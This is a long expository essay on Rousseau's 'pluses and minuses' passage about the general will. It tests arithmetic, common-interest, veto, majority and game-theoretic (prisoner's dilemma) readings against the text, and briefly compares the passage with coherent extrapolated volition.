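# Rousseau's cancelling "pluses and minuses": mathematical readings and the comparison with coherent extrapolated volition

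## What Rousseau wrote in 1762

In 1762 the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) published *Du contrat social* (*The Social Contract*), a treatise on political authority. He wanted to know how people who depend on one another can live under common laws without some of them becoming subject to the will of others. He answered that citizens should obey only the general will, which belongs to all of them and aims at the good of all. According to Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, this seemed to solve the problem because, if the general will is each citizen's own will, a citizen who is subject to nothing else obeys only himself and is still free.

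In the third chapter of Book II, Rousseau seems to explain how to find out what the general will is. One takes people's private wills, removes the pluses and minuses that cancel, and keeps the sum of the differences. Readers have found arithmetic, game theory, probability and calculus in these few lines, the *cancellation passage*, and some have dismissed them as nonsense. The passage can also be compared with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Both procedures appear to start with many individual wills, set aside what conflicts and treat the remainder as what people want together.

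### The three wills

A *particular will* is what one person wants in his or her own interest. Rousseau calls the sum of the particular wills the *will of all* (*volonté de tous*). He calls the will that aims only at the citizens' common interest the *general will* (*volonté générale*).

A citizen can have a particular will that conflicts with the general will he also has. Scott, in *The Identity of the General Will*, points to Rousseau's example of a man who regards what he owes the common cause as a gift he would rather not make. As a man he would like to keep his contribution, but as a citizen he wills the common interest it serves. Later in the book, Rousseau writes that a magistrate has three wills: one as a private individual, one as a member of the government and one as a citizen. The will he shares with his fellow magistrates is general in relation to the government but particular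 in relation to the state. Whether a will is general or particular therefore depends on the group it is compared with, and Rousseau relies on this when he discusses factions.

Rousseau locates the common interest in what individuals themselves want. He writes at the start of Book II that the clash of private interests made it necessary to found societies and that the agreement of those same interests made it possible. Whatever the different interests have in common forms the social bond. He adds that a particular will naturally tends towards preferences and the general will towards equality. In a footnote, he says that a will can be general without being unanimous, provided every vote is counted.

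It remains unclear whether the general will exists before the citizens vote or comes into being through the vote. Hatch finds both ideas in the book and little agreement among scholars on how to reconcile them. Canon (2022), in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, distinguishes three uses of the phrase: an implicit will that a body of people has, a will that an assembly declares by voting, and a will towards the common good that each citizen finds within himself. Canon takes the cancellation passage as a model of the implicit will. That is plausible for the sentence taken alone, but in the next paragraph Rousseau discusses an assembly with a decision to make.

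### The pluses and the minuses

Rousseau titles the chapter with the question of whether the general will can err. He answers that it cannot, and that it is always *droite* and always tends to the public benefit. The people's decisions can still be wrong, because people always want their own good but do not always see it. The strength of his claim depends on *droite*, which can mean "correct" or only "upright, well aimed". Scott takes it to mean that the will points in the right direction, a reading that allows it to miss the target. In his 2017 English translation of *The Social Contract*, Jonathan Bennett uses "in the right", which he calls a cowardly compromise.

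Rousseau begins the cancellation passage by saying that there is often a good deal of difference between the will of all and the general will. The general will, he says, considers only the common interest, while the will of all considers private interest and is no more than a sum of particular wills. He then tells the reader to take away from these same wills (*de ces mêmes volontés*) the pluses and minuses that destroy one another (*les plus et les moins qui s'entre-détruisent*). The general will remains as the sum of the differences (*pour somme des différences*).

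Rousseau's word "same" means that the operation starts only from the particular wills. No wise lawgiver adds anything to them, and nobody has to become less selfish before the subtraction begins.

"Differences" is harder to interpret. In arithmetic, a difference is the result of subtracting one number from another, but Rousseau does not say which two things to subtract. He may mean the distance between one citizen's will and another's, as Dobrescu (2010) reads him in *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale*. Bennett thinks Rousseau is using the word oddly and does not mean a relation between two things, so he translates *différence* as "particular will" in all five places where it bears on the sum. In Bennett's English, what is left of the particular wills adds up to the general will. This reads smoothly, but it removes the idea of a difference from the step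 where a mathematical reader most needs it.

It is also odd that Rousseau calls the remainder a sum of differences. The opening of Book II leads the reader to expect the remainder to be what the wills have in common, which is where they do not differ.

Canon illustrates the cancelling with a country that needs a turnpike and must decide how to pay for it. Every citizen would like to use the road without paying, and every citizen would also favour an evenly shared charge. Suppose there are 100 citizens, and each in turn proposes that he or she alone ride free. Citizen Jones's proposal gets one vote, her own, and 99 against, since the others would have to cover her share. The other 99 proposals fail in the same way, although nobody has voted unselfishly. The even charge remains, and each citizen wants it for his or her own benefit. Canon takes these last small variations (good for me, good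 for you) to be the differences that one adds up. A proposal to let 51 citizens ride free at the expense of the other 49 would pass, but that outcome belongs to the will of all.

The example shows how selfish votes could cancel. But the result depends partly on Canon's assumption that citizens already want the even charge as well as a free ride, whereas Rousseau subtracts from particular wills alone. Canon's assumption has some support in Book IV, where Rousseau says that even a man who sells his vote does not extinguish the general will within himself. Canon also does not offer the turnpike as a working procedure, since no citizen would know enough to carry out the deduction.

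### The footnote on d'Argenson

Rousseau comes closest to explaining the cancelling in a footnote to the word *s'entre-détruisent*, where he quotes the Marquis d'Argenson, a former French foreign minister. D'Argenson's *Considérations sur le gouvernement ancien et présent de la France* had circulated in manuscript for years before an Amsterdam publisher printed it in 1764, with a notice that Rousseau mentions the work in several notes to the *Social Contract*.

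Rousseau quotes d'Argenson as saying that every interest has different principles, and that two particular interests come to agree by opposition to a third. He says d'Argenson could have added that all interests come to agree by opposition to each person's own interest. If people had no differing interests, he writes, they would barely feel the common one, because it would never meet an obstacle. Everything would go by itself, and politics would cease to be an art.

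An example with three people shows the step from d'Argenson's remark to Rousseau's. Suppose Anna, Bruno and Clara share a well. When Clara tries to draw more than her share, Anna and Bruno combine against her, which is d'Argenson's case of two against a third. Anna and Clara do the same when Bruno tries it, as do Bruno and Clara when Anna tries it. Each person has joined two alliances and faced one, and the only thing all three alliances defended was the rule that nobody takes more than a share. Canon's hundred failed proposals have the same structure.

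Taken this way, the footnote suggests that the quantities are interests, with one person's claim as the plus and everyone else's resistance as the minus. It also suggests that conflict is useful, because the private interests that cancel make the common interest noticeable. Rousseau would therefore not have wanted identical citizens, even though they would have nothing to subtract.

### Informed citizens who do not communicate

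In the next paragraph, Rousseau considers a people who know enough about the matter they are deciding and whose citizens do not communicate with one another. He holds that their many small differences would always yield the general will, and that they would never decide badly. He does not claim that any assembly has met these conditions.

One widely read English translation makes Rousseau's wording here more arithmetical than the French. In the text that SparkNotes reprints under the title *whether the general will is fallible*, the "grand total of the small differences" gives the general will. The French is *du grand nombre de petites différences*, "from the great number of small differences". Rousseau mentions a sum in the sentences before and after, but here his point is that the differences must be many and small.

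Rousseau wants citizens to be informed because, as he has just said, the people are never corrupted but are often deceived. Dobrescu adds that citizens who inform themselves beforehand hold interests that are more truly their own, not dictated by the heads of cabals.

The ban on communication has caused more argument. Read literally, it requires citizens to decide in silence. Vinolo (2024), in *Jean-Jacques Rousseau's Subtractive Democracy*, comes close to defending this reading, arguing that individuals must ignore one another for their votes to express their real interests, because even thinking of other people introduces distortion. Dobrescu thinks Rousseau means only distorting communication, the kind that faction leaders hand down to their followers. Canon narrows the ban to vote trading and cites the later *Letters Written from the Mountain*, where Rousseau defines deliberating as weighing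 the pros and cons and has citizens state their opinions, with reasons, before they vote.

The chapter's wording gives Canon some support. Rousseau's next sentence begins with "But when" and turns to intrigues and partial associations, so he contrasts no communication with the forming of blocs and doesn't mention ordinary conversation. Still, he wrote *aucune communication*, none at all. A reading that requires voters to be independent of one another depends much more on *aucune* than Canon's does.

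### What factions do to the sum

A faction is a group of citizens that forms a will of its own and votes as a bloc. Rousseau says this will becomes general in relation to the faction's members but stays particular in relation to the state, as the magistrates' shared will does. The number of voters then falls from the number of people to the number of associations.

If 1,000 citizens each give only their own opinion, there are 1,000 wills, with many small differences among them. If the citizens form ten associations of 100, they still cast 1,000 ballots, but in Rousseau's terms there are only ten voters. The differences are fewer and the result is, in his phrase, less general. If one association then grows to 600 members, it can defeat all the others together, and a single difference replaces the sum of small ones. At that point, Rousseau says, there is no longer any general will, and the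 winning opinion is merely a particular one.

The members of a faction need not be acting in bad faith. On Scott's account, they identify with the association and with one another, and so they will its good as citizens ought to will the good of the state. Canon sees the damage as a loss of information, because a coalition hides its members' separate opinions. Dobrescu points out that the arithmetic is the same whether leaders manipulate their followers or equals band together freely, since many small differences become a few large ones either way. This seems right as a reading of the paragraph, because Rousseau's complaint there is about the number and size of the differences, and he had already dealt with deception earlier in the chapter.

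Rousseau's preferred remedy is to have no partial societies in the state, an arrangement he credits to Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta. Where such societies exist, the state should multiply them and keep them from becoming unequal, as he says Solon, Numa and Servius did. In a second footnote he quotes Machiavelli, who held that divisions harm a republic when they come with sects and partisans and can help it when they don't. So Rousseau could accept a good deal of disagreement, as long as it was spread among individuals or many small groups. Any mathematical reading therefore needs an operation that gives a worse answer when the same people, with the same initial interests, vote in blocks.

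### Three questions for any reading

Anyone who wants to turn the passage into a definite operation has to say what the quantities are, what cancels what, and what remains.

Rousseau's wording supports several readings of what the pluses and minuses measure. He writes of interests in the d'Argenson footnote, of wills or wishes in the main sentence, and of voters and the winning *avis*, or opinion, in the lines on factions. In Book IV he treats a vote as a judgment about what the general will is. The choice matters because a judgment can be wrong, whereas interests can conflict without anyone being mistaken.

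That choice determines what cancels what. One citizen's gain might offset another's loss, or everyone else's resistance might cancel one citizen's claim, as at the well. If the quantities are judgments, mistakes in one direction might offset mistakes in the other.

The remainder could be a set of shared interests, a proposal, a verdict or a number, but it has to qualify as the general will. Rousseau gives a test for this in his next chapter, where he says that every authentic act of the general will binds or favours all citizens equally. The equal charge for the turnpike passes this test, while the exemption for 51 citizens fails it regardless of the vote.

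## Early readers and the problem with plain arithmetic, 1899 to 1963

The simplest way to answer these questions is to treat each will as a number and cancelling as ordinary addition, so that 5 and −5 make 0. On this reading, Rousseau's operation changes nothing, because adding up the wills already cancels whatever can cancel. The English philosopher Bernard Bosanquet came close to the same conclusion in 1899 through a political argument that used no numbers.

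### Bosanquet on private votes

In *The Reality of the General Will* (1895), Bosanquet translated the cancellation passage and thought it raised a problem to which Rousseau "scarcely finds an answer". The problem is that a will that aims only at the common interest can exist only in the minds of individual people, and most of them are busy with their own interests. *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899) gives the cancelling a single sentence. Rousseau "fancies", Bosanquet writes, that if the particular wills fight it out freely, their differences will probably cancel. The general will then makes itself felt "like any pervading factor through a chaos of indefinite variations".

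Bosanquet did not believe that private wills could add up to a general will, even when they agreed completely. In his example, Themistocles persuaded the Athenian assembly to spend the revenue of the silver mines on a fleet instead of sharing it out among the citizens. If every citizen had preferred his own share of the money, the vote against the fleet would have been unanimous, with nothing left to cancel, but Bosanquet would still have called the result a sum of particular wills. He compares that kind of agreement to an owner's name written in every book of a library, which has nothing to do with what the books are about.

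Rousseau does say in the next chapter that the common interest, more than the number of voices, makes a will general. But dividing the silver equally would also have favoured all citizens equally, so it would have passed the test Rousseau gives in that same chapter. Bosanquet asks for more than the test requires, because he wants citizens to will what they would if they understood their own good better.

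He describes working that out by correcting what a person wants now by what she wants at all other times, then adjusting the result to fit what other people want, after their wants have gone through the same process. She would not recognise the result as her own will. This is closer to Yudkowsky's "if they knew more" than to subtraction, and it departs from Rousseau's instruction to start from "these same wills" and only take things away.

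Bosanquet also objected to the conditions Rousseau sets for a good vote. He argued that polling citizens one by one, without their associations, treats a nation as a collection of isolated individuals, and that Rousseau "is really enthroning the Will of All".

### Why cancelling changes nothing

A small example shows that Bosanquet was right about the arithmetic. Anna, Bruno and Clara, who shared a well earlier, now consider four measures. Each scores every measure by its worth to him or her after costs, so a minus means a loss.

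| Measure | Anna | Bruno | Clara | Sum | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3–0 |
| A road | 9 | −4 | −5 | 0 | 1–2 |
| A tax exemption for Bruno | −3 | 10 | −3 | 4 | 1–2 |
| A school | 8 | 7 | −1 | 14 | 2–1 |

Each citizen's column is a particular will, and the column of sums is the will of all. Cancelling the pluses and minuses gives the same sums. The school has 15 in pluses and 1 in minuses, so striking out 1 on each side leaves 14. The exemption has 10 against 6, which leaves 4. The road has 9 against 9, which leaves 0, and the well has no minuses and keeps its 9.

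This will happen with any numbers. Let P be the total of the pluses on a measure and N the total size of the minuses, so that the will of all is P − N. Cancelling takes some amount c from both sides, and

(P − c) − (N − c) = P − N.

Cancelling across measures instead doesn't help, because the total is the same. Anna's four scores add up to 17, Bruno's to 16 and Clara's to −6, which makes 27, and the totals for the four measures also add up to 27. If the general will is what remains after cancelling, and the will of all is the sum of the same wills, they are the same number, but Rousseau says there is often a good deal of difference between them.

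A defender of Rousseau could reply that by a "sum" of particular wills he means a collection, not a total. The will of all would then be like the entries in a ledger, and the general will like the balance. This does distinguish the two, but if the village adopted every measure with a positive balance, it would adopt the well, the school and Bruno's tax exemption, since Bruno's gain of 10 outweighs the 6 that the other two lose. A privilege for one man at his neighbours' expense can't be an act of the general will by Rousseau's own test.

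Addition also cannot account for Rousseau's view that factions could destroy the general will, because the total is the same however the citizens group themselves. If Anna and Bruno pool their scores, they have 6, 5, 7 and 15 on the four measures, and adding Clara's 3, −5, −3 and −1 gives 9, 0, 4 and 14 again.

In *Man and Society* (1963), the political theorist John Plamenatz called Rousseau's analogy "sheer nonsense", which is a fair verdict if cancelling means adding. Dobrescu, who reports the remark, found the same dismissal in Bonnie Honig, who wrote of "fuzzy maths" in 2007, following Seyla Benhabib in 1994.

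Rousseau may have meant something else by it, though, such as keeping only the part that all the wills share, discarding every measure that somebody opposes, or deciding by majority. With the scores in the table, adopting every measure with a positive sum selects three, discarding the contested ones leaves only the well, and deciding by majority selects the well and the school. Because the results differ, anyone who repairs the passage has to show that Rousseau's words favour one rule over the others.

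### Keeping the common part

Bertrand Russell (1945), in *A History of Western Philosophy*, proposed that everyone's self-interest has two parts, one peculiar to the individual and one common to all members of the community. As long as citizens cannot trade votes (log-rolling), their private parts pull in different directions and cancel, leaving the common part, which is the general will. He compared this to gravity. The particles of the earth and the air attract us in many directions, but the divergent pulls cancel, leaving a pull towards the earth's centre.

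Russell thought this interpretation fit Rousseau's words better than any other he could think of. It also let him explain the claim that the general will is always right, since what the citizens' self-interests have in common must represent the largest collective satisfaction of self-interest possible for them. As evidence, he quotes the sentence about citizens who do not communicate, in the English version with the "grand total of the small differences", but he does not quote the sentence about pluses and minuses.

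The idea is easy to write down. Let k be the common part and a, b and c the private parts. Then the three wills are k + a, k + b and k + c, and their sum is

3k + (a + b + c).

The private parts cancel only if a + b + c is zero. For gravity, the corresponding sum is close to zero because the earth is nearly round, though a plumb line hung beside a mountain still leans slightly towards it. Rousseau gives no comparable reason why private interests should balance.

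Private interests would come closer to cancelling, relative to the common interest, if there were many citizens. Suppose a measure is worth 3 to each of 1,000 citizens as members of the community, and that each also has a private stake of 10 for or against it, as if decided by a coin toss. The common parts add up to 3,000, while the private parts typically leave a surplus of only about 316 for or against. If the same citizens form ten associations of 100, and each association brings all its members to the same side, the typical surplus rises to about 3,160, enough to outweigh the common part. This would explain why Rousseau wanted many small differences and feared factions, and it is probably the best argument for the reading.

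But this depends on the coin toss. Where a majority has the same private interest, like the 51 would-be free riders in Canon's turnpike example, adding more citizens will not cancel it. The earlier proof also still applies. If the private parts cancel, the sum of the particular wills is already 3k, so the will of all and the general will coincide. They differ only when the private parts fail to cancel, yet Rousseau offers cancelling as the way to get from the will of all to the general will when they differ.

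One could instead compare the wills and keep only the gain that everyone shares. All three citizens gain 3 from the well, but somebody loses on each of the other measures, so only the well is left. This method does separate the general will from the will of all, and it agrees with Rousseau's account of the social bond at the opening of Book II.

The trouble is that a common part found in this way is not a "sum of differences". Subtract Bruno's will from Anna's:

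(k + a) − (k + b) = a − b.

The common part drops out of the difference between any two of the wills, so adding such differences cannot recover it. The three citizens agree completely about the well, so their differences on it add up to zero, although it is the clearest case of a common interest in the table. Taking "differences" to mean the private parts does not help either, because a + b + c does not contain k.

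Bennett's translation suggests a solution, because in it the general will is the sum of what is left of the particular wills. Anna, Bruno and Clara each have a remainder of k, so the sum is 3k. But we can subtract the right amount from Anna's will only if we already know which part of it is private, which means knowing k before we start. In Rousseau's sentence, the pluses and minuses destroy one another without anyone sorting the wills beforehand.

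There may be no single k to find. McAdam (1958), in *The general will in Rousseau's social contract*, concluded that Rousseau uses "common interest" inconsistently. On the view McAdam sets out there, an individual has a common interest only as an associate. If so, Anna acquires the common interest by belonging to the association. It is not part of what she wants for herself, so subtracting her private aims from her self-interest would not uncover it.

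Bosanquet's example of the Athenians raises a further difficulty. Each citizen would gain from a share of the silver, so the shared gain is real and the rule would keep it. Bosanquet thought the fleet was the true common interest, but looking for overlap among the citizens' actual wills would not identify it.

### Discarding what anyone opposes

A blunter rule is to strike out every measure that has both a plus and a minus. In the table this again leaves only the well, but the rule differs from keeping the common part. Suppose the citizens are also offered a market, worth 1 to Anna and 9 each to Bruno and Clara, and have money for only one project. Nobody opposes the market or the well. The well wins by 3 to 1 if only the shared gain counts, but the market wins by 19 to 9 if unopposed measures keep their full scores.

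Discarding contested measures fits the literal meaning of "destroy one another", because a plus and a minus that meet are both removed. It also has some support elsewhere in the book, since, as Bosanquet observes, Rousseau regards unanimity in the assembly as a sign that the general will is prevailing. Factions can now change the outcome. If Bruno and Clara act as one voter with a pooled score, the school is worth 6 to them, so Clara's objection no longer appears and the school is approved unopposed.

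Still, this is a strange kind of cancelling, because in arithmetic a minus removes a plus of the same size, whereas here Clara's 1 wipes out the 15 that the school is worth to Anna and Bruno. Every citizen has a veto, even one who only hopes to use the turnpike without paying. He could vote against the evenly shared charge and block it, and his particular will would then prevail over everyone else's. This reading is also hard to reconcile with Rousseau's footnote on unanimity, which he does not require.

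### Counting heads

Majority voting satisfies the footnote. Each citizen turns a score into a vote of +1 or −1, and each yes cancels one no, leaving the margin. The margins are 3 for the well, −1 for the road, −1 for the exemption and 1 for the school. Nobody has to decide whether Anna's 9 and Bruno's −4 are in the same units, and the passage gives no way to tell. The rule also fits Rousseau's lines on factions, and in Book IV he lets the majority bind the rest.

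The example also shows why he might have worried about bargains. Voting independently, the three citizens reject both the road and the tax exemption. If Anna agrees to vote for Bruno's exemption in return for his vote for her road, both measures pass by two votes to one. Anna gains 9 from the road and loses 3 on the exemption, while Bruno gains 10 from the exemption and loses 4 on the road, so each is 6 better off. Clara loses 8. The village then adopts all four measures.

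Russell thought Rousseau wanted to prevent this log-rolling. He also thought preventing it would do more harm than the log-rolling itself, since the state would have to prohibit political parties, trade unions and every church except its own. Rousseau also advised multiplying associations where they exist, but Russell thought this was an afterthought.

A majority count makes the cancelling as redundant as addition did, although it fits the later chapters. Two votes for the school and one against leave a margin of one, whether a clerk strikes out a matching pair or subtracts. The result differs from the sum of interests because Bruno's 10 and Clara's −1 are each first reduced to a single vote, a step Rousseau doesn't describe in the cancellation passage.

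A majority can also abuse its position without a bargain. If votes express interests, Canon's 51 free riders still win when each votes with full information and without consulting the others. The objection is weaker if votes express opinions about the common good, which is how the later readers who turned to probability interpreted them.

All these rules also treat the scores as fixed and leave out what the citizens expect one another to do. Anna's willingness to pay for a well, for example, may depend on whether Bruno and Clara will pay too. From the 1960s, several commentators based their readings on this kind of dependence. By the time of Dagger's *Understanding the General Will* (1981), explanations based on Pareto-optimality and the prisoner's dilemma had largely replaced those based on "real" and "higher" wills. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not co-operating,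 although all would be better off if everyone co-operated.

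## Runciman and Sen's game, 1951 to 1965

The older idea of a "real" will had reached economics before anyone applied game theory to Rousseau. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' *orderings*, meaning each person's ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. Arrow is best known for proving that no method of combining them can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. He also summarized the doctrine of the idealist philosophers, including Bosanquet, that each person has two orderings, one that governs her everyday actions and another that would apply under certain ideal conditions and is in some sense truer.

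In Bosanquet's story of the silver mines, an Athenian might rank his own share of the money first in his everyday ordering and the fleet first in his truer one. If all the Athenians' truer orderings agreed, a voting rule would have no conflict to settle. But nobody can infer a truer ordering from people's choices, so somebody has to specify it.

In *Games, justice and the general will* (1965), the British sociologist W. G. Runciman and the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that a person can have a single, consistent set of aims and still have both a particular will and a general will. Waltraud Schelkle, who translated the article into German as *Spiele, Gerechtigkeit und der allgemeine Wille*, remarks that economists seldom speak of a general will but often mean one when they write about collective rationality.

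### The two prisoners

Runciman and Sen built their argument on the prisoner's dilemma, which they credited to the mathematician A. W. Tucker. But the puzzle goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who did not rush to publicise it in journals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

A prosecutor suspects two people of committing a serious crime together but lacks the evidence to try them for it. He questions them separately and gives each a chance to confess. If both confess, he will ask for six years each instead of the usual ten. If neither does, he can still convict them of illegally possessing weapons, which carries two years. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets one year for helping the prosecution, and the other gets the full ten. The table gives the years in prison, with the first prisoner's sentence first.

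| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner stays silent | 2, 2 | 10, 1 |
| First prisoner confesses | 1, 10 | 6, 6 |

If the first prisoner expects the second to confess, he should confess too, because he will serve six years instead of ten. If he expects the second to stay silent, he should still confess, because he will serve one year instead of two. Game theorists say that confessing *dominates* silence, because it is better for him whatever the other does. The second prisoner is in the same position. If both look only to their own sentences, both confess and serve six years, although each would have served two if both had stayed silent.

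The problem is that each confession harms the other prisoner. It shortens the confessor's sentence by one year or four, and lengthens the other's by eight or five, respectively.

Letting the prisoners talk beforehand does not help. They could promise each other to stay silent, but each would still make his statement alone and would do better by breaking the promise, whether or not he expected the other to keep it. Runciman and Sen argue that the prisoners need an enforced contract. Both should be willing at once to appoint a third party who makes sure that neither confesses.

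The penalty for breaking the contract has to be large enough to make silence the better choice whatever the other prisoner does. If the third party adds two years to the sentence of anyone who confesses, a prisoner who trusts his partner will stay silent, since he would serve three years for confessing and two for silence. One who distrusts his partner will still confess and serve eight years, because he might serve ten if he stayed silent. With a five-year penalty, a prisoner who stays silent serves two years instead of six if his partner is also silent, and ten instead of eleven if his partner confesses. Both therefore stay silent and serve two years each, and the third party never has to impose the penalty.

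If the game is repeated, the threat of retaliation could deter a prisoner from confessing, even without enforcement. Runciman and Sen concede in a note that repetition can produce the better outcome under some conditions, but they add that social life rarely repeats a situation exactly. The economist Kaushik Basu points out in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* that co-operation breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both confess in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

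### One ordering, two wills

Runciman and Sen see the gap between six years and two as the core of Rousseau's distinction between the will of all and the general will. One could say that each prisoner has a general will to stay silent and a particular will to confess. They think this also gives a plain meaning to Rousseau's remark that a citizen may have to be "forced to be free", because the contract compels him to do what he himself needs everyone to do.

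The first prisoner prefers one year in prison to two, two to six, and six to ten. Both of his wills rest on this ranking. When he decides alone what to do, he does better by confessing. When he considers a rule that would bind both prisoners, he can no longer hope to be the only one who confesses, so he must choose between six years if both confess and two if both stay silent. He therefore prefers a rule of silence.

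On a reading with two orderings, each prisoner might want, in his truer ordering, to keep the total number of years in prison as low as possible. The total is 4 if both stay silent, 11 if one confesses and 12 if both do. Such a prisoner stays silent whatever his partner does, because his silence lowers the total from 12 to 11 if his partner confesses and from 11 to 4 if his partner stays silent. He therefore needs no contract or third party. Arrow's idealists escape the dilemma by supposing a better motive, whereas Runciman and Sen keep the selfish motive and change the rules.

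Runciman and Sen's reading fits the cancellation passage in that both leave people as selfish as they were. Unlike plain addition, it also lets the general will and the will of all differ without any change in what people want. But it does so by treating the will of all as the outcome the players bring about when each follows his particular will, rather than as a sum.

### How well the game fits Rousseau's text

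Runciman and Sen support the comparison with several passages in the *Social Contract*. Rousseau says that a man's private interest may lead him to act quite differently than the common interest would. He also says that the general will applies to all and comes from all, and that no citizen may demand of another what he does not do himself. Their best evidence comes from Book IV, where Rousseau describes a man who separates his own interest from everyone else's. The man sees that he cannot separate them completely, but his share of the public harm seems negligible to him beside his private gain. Runciman and Sen think this exactly describes a prisoner who breaks his promise.

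The dilemma describes a larger game better. Van der Veen (1980), in *Mutual Advantage and Equality in Rousseau's General Will*, moves it to a crowded community that lives on fish from one pond. Its members agree on a small weekly quota so that the fish will not run out. One of them then reasons that if the others keep to the quota, the fish will last whatever he takes, and if they don't, the pond will soon be empty anyway. Either way he does best to take as much as he can, and all the others can reason the same way.

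Suppose the pond has 100 fishers, and each fisher who takes 10 extra fish reduces the later catch by 20, a loss all 100 share evenly. A fisher who breaks the quota alone gains 10 fish and loses a fifth of a fish. If all 100 break it, each gains 10 and loses 20. The fifth of a fish is the negligible share of the public harm in Rousseau's sentence. A prisoner who confesses bears no such share, since his own confession can only shorten his prison term.

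Runciman and Sen also cite the lawgiver, the wise outsider who gives Rousseau's people their first laws and has to persuade them that constant restrictions are worth having. This comparison is looser, because Rousseau's citizens have trouble seeing the benefit. The prisoners already understand that two years are better than six and confess anyway, so explaining the table to them again would not change their choice.

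A bigger difficulty is that Rousseau's well-informed citizens reach the general will without communicating, whereas the two prisoners, who know every prison sentence in the table and sit in separate rooms, reach the will of all. A defender could reply that Rousseau's citizens vote on laws, while the prisoners act. If each prisoner cast a secret ballot on a binding rule against confessing, and the rule took effect only if both agreed, both would vote for it without communicating. This is a good reply, and it probably describes what Runciman and Sen's contract amounts to in a state. But it leaves Rousseau's ban on communication without a purpose, because the prisoners would vote the same way if they had talked first.

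The two prisoners are also an odd model for a body of citizens, since everyone else in the country would presumably prefer them to confess. In Rousseau's terms they are a faction, and their agreement, which Runciman and Sen call "enforced collusion", is general only in relation to the two of them. To model the general will of a whole people, a game has to include everyone the rule affects as a player. Runciman and Sen had cases of that size in mind, from bans on dropping litter to national economic policy.

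### When several rules would help everyone

Economists call a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off a *Pareto improvement*, and an outcome that allows no such change *Pareto-optimal*. Runciman and Sen say that the general will is always Pareto-optimal, but in their own game this condition excludes only one of the four outcomes, the one in which both prisoners serve six years. The other three are all Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one prisoner serves one year and the other ten.

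Runciman and Sen's more important requirement is that the general will never asks anyone to be "the long-term loser" by his own ordering of the outcomes. Without a contract, each prisoner serves six years, so a contract that left one of them with ten would fail. Both do better only if both stay silent. In effect, the test is whether a rule is a Pareto improvement on having no rule.

Often more than one rule passes. Runciman and Sen imagine a country where some drivers own cars with the steering wheel on the left and prefer to drive on the right, while the others own cars with the wheel on the right and prefer to drive on the left. Everyone prefers either rule to none, so the general will ranks both rules above having no rule but does not rank one above the other.

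They propose settling the matter by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote with a coin toss to break a tie. All the drivers could accept such a procedure in advance, since even a decision against them is better than none. Runciman and Sen hold that a law chosen this way would express the general will. They add that in a case like this the general will aims at both the common interest and a just settlement of conflicting interests.

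The example of the drivers is closer to Rousseau's arithmetic than that of the prisoners, although Runciman and Sen don't make the comparison. If each driver gets 3 points from the rule that suits her car, 2 from the other rule and none from having no rule, then either rule gives every driver at least 2 points, and only the third point is in dispute. With 500 drivers on each side, the disputed points cancel and the shared interest in having some rule remains, much as in Russell's picture of private interests pulling against one another. With a 600 to 400 split, the disputed points don't cancel, and the majority gets its way.

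The cancelling does not determine where the country should drive in either case. The drivers already know that any rule is better than none, and they vote only to pick one, whereas the vote in Book IV is a judgment about what the general will is.

### When one side must lose

Runciman and Sen admit that their account does not apply where co-operation cannot benefit everyone. In a zero-sum conflict, one side gains exactly what the other loses. If Anna and Bruno both claim the same strip of land, each metre that goes to Anna is a metre less for Bruno, and no change to the division can benefit both. The general will then does not determine who should get what, unless a rule that disadvantages Bruno today serves his interests in the long run.

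If Anna and Bruno expect many boundary disputes, both may prefer a rule for settling them to fighting over each one. Runciman and Sen hold that the general will can require such a rule. Both can gain from the rule because fighting harms them both. Once that harm is counted, the choice between a rule and no rule is no longer zero-sum, even though each separate dispute is.

The difficulty grows if the players start out unequal. Runciman and Sen take a very rich player and a very poor one and ask what would make a game of redistribution between them fair. Game theory by itself gives no answer. The American philosopher John Rawls had offered one in his 1958 article *Justice as Fairness*, where he treats rules as just if people would have committed themselves to them as free equals, before they had particular disputes to win. Runciman and Sen found this convincing as an account of justice but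 declined to build it into the general will, because they did not want anyone coerced in the name of principles he would supposedly have accepted in a state of nature.

### The general will and justice

Runciman and Sen used sets to make three claims about how Rawls's idea of justice relates to Rousseau's general will. *S* is the set of rules that are socially just by Rawls's test, and *G* is the set of rules that the general will clearly requires.

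- Every rule in G is also in S.
- S may contain rules that are not in G.
- It can be hard to decide whether a rule outside G belongs to S.

The prisoners' contract illustrates the first claim. It makes both prisoners better off, so both would have accepted it before knowing which prisoner they would be. Between the two of them, enforcing the contract is just and breaking it is unjust.

Runciman and Sen's example for the second claim is a progressive income tax, which takes a larger share from people who earn more. Suppose one citizen earns 100 and another earns 20, and the tax moves 30 from the first to the second, leaving them with 70 and 50. If neither had known beforehand which income would be his, both might have accepted the tax as protection against ending up with 20. The tax would then be in S. It isn't in G, because the citizen who actually earns 100 loses 30.

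The same tax illustrates the third claim. Someone who thinks income should reward merit might reject the tax even without knowing what he would earn, while someone who puts need first would accept it. Runciman and Sen take this to be a conflict of principles, not merely of vested interests. People can disagree on these grounds about whether the tax is in S, but not about the prisoners' contract, which is better for each prisoner whatever he thinks about merit and need.

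Whether the tax is in G depends on what one compares it with. The rich citizen loses 30 compared with the same society without the tax. But he may owe most of his 100 to laws that protect property and enforce contracts. If he would have had only 10 in a country with no laws, a legal order that includes the tax and leaves him 70 is a large improvement for him too. Runciman and Sen compare a rule with what people would get if each followed his own strategy, but this does not settle how many of the existing laws one should imagine away. Van der Veen takes the baseline to be the existing state of society. Rousseau uses the state of nature when he sets out the gains from the social contract, and that baseline would bring more redistribution within the general will than Runciman and Sen allow.

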